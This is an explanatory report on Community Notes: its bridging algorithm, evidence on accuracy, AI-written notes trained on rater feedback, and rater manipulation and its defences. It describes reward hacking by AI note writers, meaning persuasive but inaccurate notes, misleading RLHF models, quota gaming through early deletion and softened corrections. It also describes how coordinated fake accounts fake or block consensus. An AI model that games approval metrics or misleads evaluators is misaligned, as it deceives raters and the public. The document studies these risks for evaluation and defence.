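Suppose half the raters are on the left and half on the right, and half of each side trusts health agencies. A note about vaccines cites one of these agencies, and 90% of the raters who trust the agencies find it helpful, compared with 20% of those who don't. Approval is then 55% on each political side, so the line is flat, and the note fails with an intercept of 0.38. The algorithm rates the note as mediocre and uncontroversial, even though left and right agreed on it among people who trust the agencies, and each side was split by whether they do.

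The real data contain many such notes. Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically. Of these, X published 71.5% of the fifth that divided raters least along the second dimension and 11.7% of the fifth that divided them most.

Adding the second dimension would not get these notes published, because their intercepts are low in both versions of the model. Some may also be less helpful. X would have to change the rule itself. It could require agreement across both divides, which would publish fewer notes, or accept agreement across either, which would publish more.

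Using a single dimension can also lead the algorithm to publish a note it should not. The Oversight Board warns that two large groups that disagree about most things may share a prejudice against a minority, and a note reflecting that prejudice could then pass as agreement across the divide. As with Polis, the objections of a minority spread evenly across both sides barely count. If a tenth of each side rejects a note and everyone else approves, the note still scores 0.73, well above the threshold.

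Non-governmental organisations from South Asia gave the Board some evidence that majorities dominate Community Notes this way in India, where political divisions overlap with religion, language, ethnicity and caste. The Board considered the evidence limited but the risk plausible. Experts also told the Board that there is no technical barrier to a bridging algorithm handling several divides at once.

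### Evidence on accuracy, belief and trust

The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from Allen and colleagues (2024), who sampled 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found the information accurate in 97% of them, although only 49% of the cited sources were of high quality. Vaccine claims often have a clear scientific answer, so the figure may not carry over to notes about wars or elections. The Oversight Board found the wider research divided. In some studies, ordinary people's combined judgements approached the accuracy of professional fact-checkers, while in others crowds were less accurate.

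To test whether notes change what readers believe, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 15,935 Twitter users in April 2022, none of them Birdwatch contributors. Each person saw a post that contributors had annotated, and a random subset also saw the note. People who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. But the notes had no significant effect on how accurate people said the post was. The team suspects that some readers accept a correction and still feel that the post expresses a larger truth.

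An earlier survey of 7,387 users compared the algorithm with the 84% rule. Notes that the algorithm selected made people 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes that passed the 84% rule. Democrats rated the algorithm's choices about 3 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about 10 points. The team had used this survey to choose the algorithm from several candidates, so the comparison probably overstates its advantage.

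Even with the improved selection, Democrats in the surveys were more likely than Republicans to find the selected notes helpful (nearly 80% versus close to half). Contributors on both sides of the algorithm's scale may like a note that much of the wider public doesn't.

The surveys also don't show that the notes were true. The team called a note "objectively informative" if it reduced agreement with the post, but a persuasive false note could do the same.

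The main evidence on trust is a survey experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues (2024), which found that people trusted community notes more than simple misinformation flags. Unlike a simple flag, a note explains what is wrong with a post, so the extra trust may come more from the explanation than from the cross-viewpoint vote behind the note.

### Effects on the spread of posts

Twitter also ran a randomised test on its live platform, showing notes to some users and hiding them from others. People who could see a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. Because Twitter chose at random who saw the notes, differences between the posts can't explain the gap.

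This result describes people who see a post with its note already attached, but many people see the post earlier. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared the overall spread of posts that received notes with a synthetic control, an estimate of how the same posts would have spread without notes. They also found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts. The Oversight Board cites other research that found notes may come too late to reduce engagement during the early, most viral stage.

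### Notes that appear late or never

Most notes never reach the public. In X's data to January 2025, which Selvam and colleagues analysed, 59.7% of ratings were "helpful", but few notes passed:

| Status | Notes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Currently Rated Helpful | 145,000 | 7.9% |
| Needs More Ratings | 1,630,000 | 88.1% |
| Currently Rated Not Helpful | 73,300 | 4.0% |

The share may have risen slightly since then. The Social Media Lab put it at 10.9% in *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* (2026).

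"Needs More Ratings" is a misleading label, since it covers every note with a middling score. Note 1 in the worked example would receive it after 100 ratings, and more ratings with the same split would not change its status. Some of the 88.1% have too few ratings, some divide raters, and some are poor. X also deliberately set a high threshold for showing notes, because Wojcik and colleagues considered it worse to show a bad note than to miss a good one.

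X publishes notes on contentious subjects least often. Andreou and Sirivianos found that it published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, but 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. Notes in smaller languages face a shortage of ratings. X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% overall, but the median Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall. Adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate was slightly above average, and only Hindi, of the ten language communities studied, remained below average.

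The notes that do pass often arrive late. The Oversight Board cites one analysis with an average delay of 26 hours and another in which notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post. At the height of the 2024 riots that followed the killings in Southport, England, five accounts that had spread false information published 1,060 posts, only one of which received a note.

Meta's version has had similar difficulties since it replaced professional fact-checking in the United States in 2025. That year, Meta reported publishing about 6% of proposed notes. The Decoder reports in *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match for AI disinformation* (2026) that this amounted to around 900 notes in the first six months. Over the same period, Meta used fact-checkers' work to label about 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union. Meta can apply one fact-check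 to many posts, so the difference in the amount of checking is smaller than the difference between these figures.

Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out when it expands the programme abroad. In March 2026, the Board advised against introducing notes in countries in crisis or prolonged conflict. It also recommended leaving out, at least at first, countries with repressive governments, a history of large disinformation networks or persistent obstacles to internet access. It urged "extreme caution" where political violence grows out of divisions that don't fit a single axis.

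The Board had little data from Meta and relied mostly on research about X, so its opinion identifies risks but doesn't measure how often they occur. The Board also saw advantages. Notes add information without removing speech, and they can reach subjects and languages that fact-checkers don't cover. But contributors often cite fact-checkers as sources, so cutting support for fact-checkers could weaken the notes.

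### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

*Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) describes a note's quality in this kind of model as the part of its ratings that ideology doesn't explain. That part can reflect accuracy, but it can also reflect clear writing, a polite tone or a belief that both sides share.

Suppose half of all proposed notes are accurate, and each camp approves 60% of accurate notes and 20% of inaccurate ones. If one camp approves a note, the chance that it is accurate rises from 50% to 75%. If the other camp judges independently and also approves, the chance rises to 90%. But if the two camps always reach the same verdict, the chance stays at 75%.

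Agreement is therefore evidence of accuracy only under certain conditions:

- Raters in each camp approve accurate notes more often than inaccurate ones, which requires reliable sources that they can check.
- The camps tend to make different mistakes. If both hold the same false belief, they may approve notes that repeat it and reject notes that correct it.
- Raters judge independently and in good faith, without copying each other or coordinating.
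- The viewpoint scale captures the division that biases people's judgement of the note in question.

The conditions are easiest to meet for scams, because neither camp has a reason to defend the post. A 2025 study by Solovev and Pröllochs, cited by Andreou and Sirivianos, provides some evidence for the first condition. In that study, linking to an outside source multiplied the odds of a "helpful" judgement by 2.33, while links to highly biased sources from either side lowered those odds.

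A lack of agreement is much weaker evidence that a note is wrong. In the example with independent camps, 64% of accurate notes fail to win over both camps, and 40% of the notes that fail are accurate. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts on X for which contributors had proposed accurate notes. Users never saw the notes for 74% of those posts.

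## Language models trained on Community Notes ratings

Language models can research and draft notes much faster than the volunteers who write for Community Notes. X publishes its contributors' ratings, which record what people with opposing views found helpful, and in 2025 researchers proposed training models on them. X has since opened note writing to AI, and by June 2026 one system run by X's own team was writing about half of the notes shown to the public.

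### The predicted note intercept as a reward

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed that people and language models should both write notes but that only people should rate them. Three of the nine co-authors worked on Community Notes at X. Their training method, reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), adapts RLHF in three steps:

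1. A reward model learns from past ratings to predict how several types of rater would judge a draft note.
2. The system combines these predictions into an expected note intercept, the score that Community Notes uses for helpfulness.
3. Training adjusts the writing model so that its drafts have higher expected intercepts.

DeepMind's consensus-writing systems also predict each person's reaction before combining the results. Predicting ratings separately for each type of rater shows which types are likely to object, information that a single predicted score would lose.

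Suppose again that two camps have viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5, so the intercept is the average of their approval rates minus 0.17. A draft that accuses a politician of lying might have a predicted approval rate of 90% in one camp and 20% in the other, giving an expected intercept of 0.38. A rewrite that gives the correct figure and links to its source might have predicted rates of 70% and 64%, giving an expected intercept of 0.50, so training would favour the rewrite.

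However, rewarding the intercept alone doesn't always reward agreement. A draft with 100% approval in one camp and 40% in the other has an expected intercept of 0.53, so it would get a higher reward than the rewrite. X wouldn't show that note, because its rules also limit how far a note's support can depend on viewpoint. Li and colleagues' outline has no such limit, so a developer would need to add one to the reward.

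The proposal did not include an experiment. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses the name RLCF, but for training on citation counts, which measure a paper's total popularity rather than its support across opposing groups.

### Helpfulness hacking and bland notes

Raters judge whether a note seems helpful, so a model can learn to get higher ratings without making its notes more accurate. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking". They warn that more capable models could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, which would make errors harder for raters to spot.

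The earlier example with two independent camps shows how such damage could look like a large improvement to anyone who tracks only the pass rate. In that example, each camp approved 60% of accurate notes and 20% of inaccurate ones. Suppose training makes every note more persuasive, so that each camp approves 70% of accurate notes and 50% of inaccurate ones. The share of notes that pass rises from 20% to 37%, but the share of passing notes that are accurate falls from 90% to 66%.

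Li and colleagues' main safeguard is to leave the final decision to human raters. They also suggest giving raters AI tools to check a note's claims. In one version, one model generates arguments against the note, another generates arguments for it, and the rater judges between them. This could expose errors that a rater would recognise once they were pointed out, but the tools could make the same mistakes as the models that write the notes. Li and colleagues suggest that future training could teach the note-writing models to verify sources automatically, but the reward they outline has no separate term for accuracy.

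They also expect a model that maximises the predicted score to settle on one bland, inoffensive style, and its notes could crowd out more expressive human writing. They propose extra reward for notes that try a new style, framing or line of research, with human notes as examples. The platform could also group near-identical notes and ask people to rate only a few distinct ones.

A two-sentence correction doesn't need a distinctive voice, so a bland style does less harm than leaving out a relevant fact because one side dislikes it. A bonus for novelty might make the style more varied, but the model could still omit the fact because including it would lower the predicted ratings.

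### Experiments with models trained for approval

Researchers have measured how training for approval affects honesty in other settings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. The researchers then trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers to questions or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the perfect reward did not encourage better explanations, so evaluators often said they were unsure.

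A bridging reward should remove part of this problem. A partisan jibe raises approval in one camp and lowers it in the other, so a model gains little from it. But people of every political view may trust fluent prose or a long list of sources without opening the links. A model that exploits such habits gets full credit because both camps approve. The result with the perfect reward applies more directly to Community Notes, because an accurate note with a weak explanation can also fail to persuade raters there.

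El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. In each setting, greater success came with more harmful behaviour:

| Setting | Gain | Accompanying change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
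| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The largest percentage may partly reflect a low starting rate, since a rise from 1% to 3% of posts would be a 200% increase.

Sales, votes and engagement all measure total support. A candidate can gain votes with rhetoric that appeals to one side and repels the other, but RLCF would discount much of that gain. Community Notes raters also set out to judge corrections, unlike most customers and social media users. As in El and Zou's set-up, though, the model would train against simulated raters and could learn to exploit errors in the simulation. Neither experiment used a bridging reward, so the size of the effect under RLCF is unknown.

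### The AI Note Writer API and the Community Writer

On 2 September 2025, X admitted the first AI writer through its AI Note Writer API, which lets developers run programs that propose notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the API and its largest user, the Community Writer, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which also makes the Grok language models, so their paper is the company's account of its own system. Most of their figures cover 2 to 29 June 2026.

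The interface gives writers four feeds of posts that may need a note. The smallest carries about 430 posts a day, each with note requests from several users. The largest carries about 24,400 and includes posts with weaker signs that a note is needed, such as a user asking Grok whether the post is true. Posts also reach the largest feed sooner, at a median age of about 3 hours compared with 10 hours in the smallest.

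New writers must first pass automated checks for broken links, abuse and opinionated wording on 50 notes. Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 published a note for rating and 19 remained active.

The Community Writer uses the same public interface as everyone else. Two models research each post and draft notes: Grok 4.20, a general model that works from detailed instructions, and CN Grok, a version of Grok that the company trained further on Community Notes data. If drafts from both models pass the system's filters, the Community Writer always submits CN Grok's and only sometimes adds Grok 4.20's.

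CN Grok may be the closest thing to RLCF in public use, but Miller and colleagues disclose little about its training. They write that it uses information about "what people previously found helpful", but they don't say whether it involved reinforcement learning, whether the reward was a predicted note intercept, or whether any part of the reward depended on accuracy or variety.

The company has released the Community Writer's code and prompts, along with training code for the smaller models that select posts and delete notes. Outside developers would still struggle to reproduce CN Grok because X prohibits them from using its API or content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model.

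### Filters and early deletion

Before writing anything, the Community Writer uses a post's content, its author's history and users' reactions so far to estimate whether the post is likely to receive a helpful note. In the largest feed, the system keeps 17% of posts, including about three quarters of those on which a human-written note succeeded.

The system then filters its own drafts. The first two filters concentrate on what raters are likely to accept. One uses a customised Grok model to predict whether raters will find each draft helpful. The other compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, and rejects it if it repeats a specific mistake. For posts with pictures or video, the system also checks the evidence by examining screenshots of the cited pages. If a note claims that a picture is out of context, the source must contain exactly the same picture.

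These filters select notes by predicted support, regardless of what reward CN Grok learned from. DeepMind's systems select among finished drafts in a similar way. In the largest feed, the Community Writer submitted notes for only 12% of the posts it had drafted notes for.

After notes are submitted, a statistical model checks their ratings every 60 seconds and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. It uses separate counts for raters on each side of the viewpoint scale and in the middle. It normally requires five ratings, but it can delete a note after three or four if its confidence is high enough.

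Early deletion saves volunteers from rating hopeless notes, but it gives the first few raters a lot of influence. They can get a note deleted before people with other views see it, which could also help anyone trying to manipulate the result.

### The hit rate and its quotas

X limits how many notes each AI writer can submit. The limit depends on a hit rate:

hit rate = (H − N) / (H + N + U)

Here H is the number of recent notes rated helpful, N the number rated not helpful and U the number still undecided. With 30 helpful, 6 not helpful and 164 undecided notes, a writer has a hit rate of (30 − 6) / 200, or 12%. The main part of the quota formula is as follows:

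| Hit rate, h | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | about 300 × h, but at least 5 |
| 5% to 10% | 15 + 700 × (h − 0.05) |
| 10% to 15% | 50 + 3,000 × (h − 0.10) |
| 15% to 20% | 200 + 6,000 × (h − 0.15) |
| 20% or more | 500 |

With a 12% hit rate, the writer can submit 110 notes a day. Raising the hit rate from 10% to 20% increases the quota from 50 to 500. Other rules prevent sudden jumps in volume and limit a writer to at most five notes a day after a run of unhelpful ones.

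An AI writer that only matched the average human would have a quota of only five notes a day. Among human notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are helpful and 9.0% are not helpful. The hit rate is the difference between the two, or 1.4%.

Deleting notes early can protect a writer's quota, because X still counts a deleted note in the total but doesn't subtract it as a failure. Suppose that out of 100 notes, 15 would be rated helpful, 8 would be rated not helpful and 77 would stay undecided. The writer's hit rate would be 7% and its quota 29 notes a day. If it deleted the eight failures before they received a verdict, its hit rate would be 15% and its quota 200. This would save raters some work, but the writer's notes would be no better.

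The formula also gives writers a reason to avoid contested posts. X calculates the hit rate over the past 14 days and over the last 100 notes, then uses the higher figure. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so writers aren't penalised for choosing posts that few people see. But a note that gets many ratings and splits the camps still counts in full and adds nothing to H.

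Andreou and Sirivianos found that 27.2% of notes about scams were published, compared with 6.7% of notes about immigration. If we treat these shares as hit rates, a writer that covered only scams could submit 500 notes a day, while one that covered only immigration could submit 26. A writer that devoted 35% of its notes to immigration and the rest to scams would still have a hit rate of 20%. It could therefore submit 500 notes a day, including 175 about immigration, nearly seven times as many as the writer that covered only immigration.

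The quota therefore most disadvantages specialists in divisive subjects, while writers who cover a broad range of subjects can offset contested notes with easy ones. A specialist whose hit rate drops below 5% also loses access to the larger feeds and has to wait longer for posts.

The Community Writer's post-selection model adds to this pressure because it learns from whether a post ended up with a helpful note. If accurate notes on a subject keep failing, the model learns to predict that other posts on that subject won't get a helpful note either. Miller and colleagues justify such filtering as a way to save raters' time, and a note that X never shows does little for the public. But if AI writers stop writing notes on contested posts, those posts depend even more on human volunteers, who face no such quota and can write about any post.

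### The platform's results for June 2026

In the June data, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. Its notes received 55% of all views of helpful notes.

Its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to reach helpful status as those from all other writers combined, and it produced almost four times as many shown notes per rating, though neither comparison measures accuracy. Early deletion explains part of the difference in shown notes per rating, because a deleted note stops collecting ratings.

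The Community Writer was also fast. When it and another writer both had a surviving note on the same post, its note came first 60% of the time.

AI wrote notes on posts where humans had proposed none. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no note proposed by a human, while 30% had none proposed by an AI. Miller and colleagues infer that volunteers saw the AI notes, found them helpful and felt no need to write their own. But some volunteers may never have seen the post, or may have lost interest because an AI usually wrote a note first. Li and colleagues had warned that AI could weaken volunteers' motivation in this way.

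The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and 20 September 2026. The rise was so large that AI probably didn't just replace human notes, although nobody can observe how many notes people would have written without AI.

### Who writes the AI notes

Journalists and outside researchers have tracked this growth using X's public data. In November 2025, Mantzarlis reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X* that a single AI account had published 1,143 notes since 1 September. An early analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

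Indicator described the people gaining influence as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Miller and colleagues' later paper suggests that this description was at best incomplete. The Community Writer, which operates through several accounts, wrote 52% of all shown notes in June, so the platform's own team probably produced much of the output that Indicator had counted a month earlier.

Li and colleagues imagined many competing writers whose differences would help keep the notes varied. Instead, the organisation that sets the scoring rules and quotas also runs the dominant writer. Miller and colleagues stress that their system gets no special treatment, and human raters still decide which notes appear. But when one system writes half the notes, any tendency or weakness it has affects a large share of what the public sees.

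### How AI notes compare with human notes

Three studies compare how often AI and human notes reach helpful status. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (June 2026), by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers the first seven months of AI-written notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers a later period. Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer for *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts.

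| Study | Period | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The bottom row reverses the usual result, and the choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. Human notes succeeded twice as often on the posts in Li and Bakker's sample as across the whole platform. AI writers work from feeds of posts that users have already flagged, where any note may have a better chance of succeeding. The choice of posts may therefore contribute as much to the AI advantage in the first two rows as the quality of the writing does.

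R Street Institute also found that, among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. The institute argues that undecided notes never received a full evaluation, and that steering raters towards the most successful writers could nearly double the number of corrections people see.

That argument depends on undecided notes doing as well as decided ones. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for helpful status. The other 46% had at least ten and were still undecided, in some cases because raters disagreed about them. Leaving out all undecided notes therefore removes much of the evidence about contested subjects.

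Timing complicates comparisons with human notes, even on the same posts. X gave Li and Bakker's writer access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Regularisation lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

Li and Bakker therefore analysed 108,169 individual ratings on the algorithm's scale from 0 to 1, adjusting for differences between raters and between notes. AI notes scored 0.098 higher than human notes among raters in the middle of the viewpoint scale, 0.095 higher among those on the left, and 0.012 higher among those on the right. AI notes thus did at least as well as human notes with every group, but almost all of the improvement came from the centre and the left.

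As a further check, they recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. About 2.4% of AI notes and 1.9% of human notes would have reached helpful status, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The reasons raters gave are more informative about helpfulness hacking. Raters credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58% versus 51%) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15% versus 22%), but marked them as incorrect about as often (24% versus 23%). So the AI notes' better ratings reflected sources and tone more than any perceived reduction in errors. Helpfulness hacking might look like this in its early stages, but better sources are a real improvement, and outside credibility ratings confirmed that the AI cited more reliable sites. Li and Bakker also hadn't trained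 their models on Community Notes ratings.

Raters more often said that an AI note wasn't needed (37% versus 26%). The AI writer sometimes took jokes, satire or personal opinions literally and corrected them.

Li, Bakker and two members of De's team co-wrote the RLCF proposal, so their studies are not fully independent of it. All of these comparisons measure how raters responded, so finding out whether AI notes are true would require checking a sample against the evidence, as Allen and colleagues did with vaccine notes.

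### Written feedback from raters

A model can learn from ratings that a note failed, but not how to fix it. Li and colleagues suggested that raters could also write comments, which a model could use to revise the note immediately. In February 2026, X introduced a version of this idea called Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and rewrites it in response to suggestions.

De and colleagues examined 19,146 versions of these notes. The final versions had higher helpfulness scores than the first drafts, especially after many rounds of revision. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were among the most useful. Suggestions from people at the political extremes led to smaller improvements, which is consistent with a score that rewards agreement across opposing groups.

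Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status. Collaborative notes received a median of five raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Each revision also started with no ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. The notes may still be worth having, because 77% of the posts they addressed had no other proposed note.

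### Accurate notes that raters do not pass

A researcher who built an AI writer to correct rumours about the 2026 American midterm elections found that accurate, neutral wording often isn't enough for a note to be rated helpful. One of the AI's notes, on a false story about a politician's mental health, received only five ratings. Contributors had proposed more than 100 notes on the most prominent posts spreading the story, and only about 2% had reached helpful status when the researcher checked. With so many notes to rate, some may have failed because they got too few ratings rather than because raters rejected them.

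In another case, influencers claimed that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed the claim. People and AI writers both submitted notes, but none passed, and lack of evidence was not the main obstacle.

The researcher's AI writer has since started covering health too, partly to improve its numbers and gain more quota. Its notes on topics like the causes of body odour do well, but raters respond very negatively to notes saying that studies show COVID-19 vaccines are safe. Li and Bakker found that their own writer had a particularly large advantage on health and medicine, but an average for the whole subject can hide differences like this. The midterms example is the account of one operator, who also judged which notes were accurate.

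These cases point to a problem for RLCF that better predictions of ratings would not solve. An accurate note about vaccines that one camp rejects may get as low a reward as a careless note that both camps find mediocre. A model could then get a higher reward by choosing an easier post, or by softening the correction until it no longer contradicts the false claim.

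## Raters who fake or block agreement, and the defences

Community Notes and the AI systems that write for it depend on raters giving their honest opinions. A group that controls several accounts can produce synthetic consensus, the false appearance of agreement across viewpoints. A group can also block a note by withholding the agreement it needs, which takes less deception. Labellers who compare a chatbot's answers can fake or block agreement in similar ways.

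### Why extra votes from one side achieve little

Under majority rule, anyone with enough accounts can get a note shown. Bridging removes most of the value of extra votes from one side. Suppose again that two camps sit at +0.5 and −0.5, so that a note's intercept is the average of their approval rates minus 0.17. A note has 50 raters in each camp, with 60% approval in the first and 10% in the second, so its intercept is 0.18. If 200 more supporters join from the first camp, total approval rises from 35% to 78%, but the intercept rises only to 0.34. Even unanimous support in that camp would leave it at 0.38, below the threshold of 0.40.

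Fifty new supporters in the second camp would raise approval there to 55%, just enough for the note to pass. But the algorithm cannot check that they really belong to that camp. It infers viewpoints from past ratings, so an account can fake a viewpoint by rating as someone who holds it would.

### How many notes a few accounts could lift

Selvam and colleagues measured this weakness using real ratings up to January 2025, without affecting notes on the live platform. They first added 100 simulated accounts to the ratings data to test whether accounts under common control could pass for people who disagree. The algorithm assigned these accounts viewpoints ranging from −0.4 to 0.4.

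The team then estimated how many extra ratings each note less than two weeks old would need to cross the threshold. The table shows the share of these notes that would need fewer than ten.

| Notes with an intercept below | Viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | **10.7%** |
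| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes the wider range of viewpoints found among real raters. The simulated accounts reached only a narrower range, for which the figure is 7.0%. Notes that raters had clearly rejected were safe, and notes with many ratings were generally harder to move.

If a few accounts can get a note displayed, its appearance no longer shows that people with different views found it helpful. A handful of ratings could also push many displayed notes below the threshold.

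These figures describe the core scoring model alone, without X's other safeguards. They also exclude the new ratings a note attracts once it is public, which may cause it to lose its status again. However, the team's method may overstate how many ratings a note needs. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, so their description of X's safeguards is the company's own account.

### When a "not helpful" rating raises the score

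Selvam and colleagues also proved that a "not helpful" rating can increase a note's helpfulness score. The algorithm fits a line to the ratings and uses the line's height at viewpoint 0 as the score. If all of a note's raters are close together on the left and like it, their ratings hardly constrain the line's slope. A single "not helpful" rating from someone further left can then tilt the line so that it rises towards the right, which increases its height at 0. The algorithm then scores the note as if it appealed to the right, although nobody on the right has rated it.

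A sincere contributor could cause this by accident. X's other rules reduce the damage, because a steep line can exceed the limit on a note's viewpoint factor and X also requires some support from both sides.

### Blocking helpful notes

Suppose a note has 70% approval in each of two equal camps, which gives it an intercept of 0.53. If 40% of one camp's raters reject it regardless of its quality, that camp's approval falls to 42%, the intercept falls to 0.39 and the note fails. A fifth of all raters have then blocked the note without having to hide their viewpoint.

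Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this threat in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* by running X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters, with a mix of ratings that matched the real one. Because they set each note's true helpfulness themselves, they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. In the mildest condition, 30% to 40% of helpful notes went unpublished. That share rose above 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of published notes fell short of the standard for publication. But many mistakes were small. In the mildest condition, published notes were on average about 1% less helpful than the notes that deserved publication.

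The team then added bad raters, who rejected notes because they were helpful. When about 12% of raters always did this, without coordinating, the algorithm published no helpful notes. In another version, bad raters rejected only helpful notes with one particular slant. When about 20% of raters did this, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes with that slant, while other notes were unaffected. Polarisation and a tendency to rate mainly one side's notes made the algorithm more fragile. In the worst combination, about 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

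The algorithm's filter for raters who often contradict its verdicts explains much of this. When bad raters are rare, the filter catches nearly all the consistent ones. Once they reach about 12%, they change the verdicts, so their ratings start to look reliable. When bad raters targeted one slant, most of the people the filter removed were honest.

Selvam and colleagues asked how few ratings could change the status of one real note, whereas Truong and colleagues asked what share of all raters could corrupt the whole system. The Truong team's copy of X's data contains about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be roughly 138,000 people. A campaign against a few notes would need far fewer people, because only those who rate the notes affect their scores.

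Some of the simulation's assumptions also favour the bad raters. These raters always know how helpful a note truly is, and they come from across the viewpoint scale. Real partisans would mostly share a viewpoint, so the algorithm could attribute part of their hostility to that viewpoint. The simulation also counts a note as published once it passes the basic thresholds, leaving out X's additional checks.

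Neither study measures how often manipulation happens. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 Wired report of politically motivated down-rating, along with research suggesting that contributors often want to correct their political opponents. Investigators can't see motives in ratings, so an organised campaign can look like a group of raters who sincerely dislike a note. Suppression of one side should at least show up as a drop in how many of its notes are published. In the simulation, the published share of targeted notes fell from about 20% to 1%. But to detect such a drop, an investigator would need to know each note's slant, and the algorithm's estimates of slant became less accurate as the number of bad raters grew.

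### What the defences cost

Selvam and colleagues estimate that getting one note past the core model would cost about $30, nearly all of it for accounts with verified phone numbers. A platform can raise this cost in several general ways, each with a drawback:

| Defence | What it makes harder | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter identity checks | Running many accounts | Shuts out some genuine contributors |
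| Tests that block automated rating | Rating in bulk | Slows down volunteers |
| A higher threshold or more required ratings | Moving a note across the threshold | Fewer good notes appear, and later |

X also looks for accounts with unusually similar rating patterns. It can discard their ratings, or recalculate scores without them to see which notes change most. A coordinated group becomes easier to spot each time it reuses the same accounts. But people who share an interest may also rate alike, so a strict setting could discard honest contributors' ratings.

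Another check recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the score falls too far, the note needs more ratings. This limits the influence of a few busy accounts, but it delays notes that rely on the most committed volunteers.

X requires at least four "helpful" ratings, and sometimes more, from each side of the viewpoint scale. This rule stops campaigns from one side. It does little against synthetic consensus, because the accounts involved already appear to come from both sides. In a language with few raters, a good note may also take a long time to get its fourth "helpful" rating from the smaller side.

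X's newest defence, which it deployed as part of the study, limits the advantage of choosing which notes to rate. X already asks contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed called "Needs Your Help". It now calculates a second score using only these solicited ratings, and doesn't show the note if the two scores differ too much. A group can still rate any note, but it can't choose which accounts X asks. If X sampled 1% of contributors, the group would need about 100 times as many accounts, and the estimated cost would rise from $30 to about $3,000.

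That estimate comes from a cost model, not from a test against real attackers. Small samples also make the second score unreliable. With ten solicited ratings and a true approval rate of 60%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. X therefore has to tolerate large gaps between the two scores or block some good notes by chance.

Apart from discarding suspicious ratings, these checks can only stop a note from appearing, so they can't help an accurate note that a determined camp has voted down. They may even make suppression worse on a platform where most notes already lack a verdict. Truong and colleagues suggest encouraging people to rate notes from every side and filtering out raters who consistently undervalue published notes. Both ideas address suppression directly, but the filter could also remove people who object to bad notes.

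### Open data and security

X's published code and ratings let outsiders check its decisions. They also help manipulators estimate how the algorithm will treat accounts and notes, even though X delays releasing the ratings by 48 hours. Selvam and colleagues see no way to make such modelling much harder without sacrificing transparency. X's terms forbid using the data for manipulation, but that won't stop someone who is already breaking the rules.

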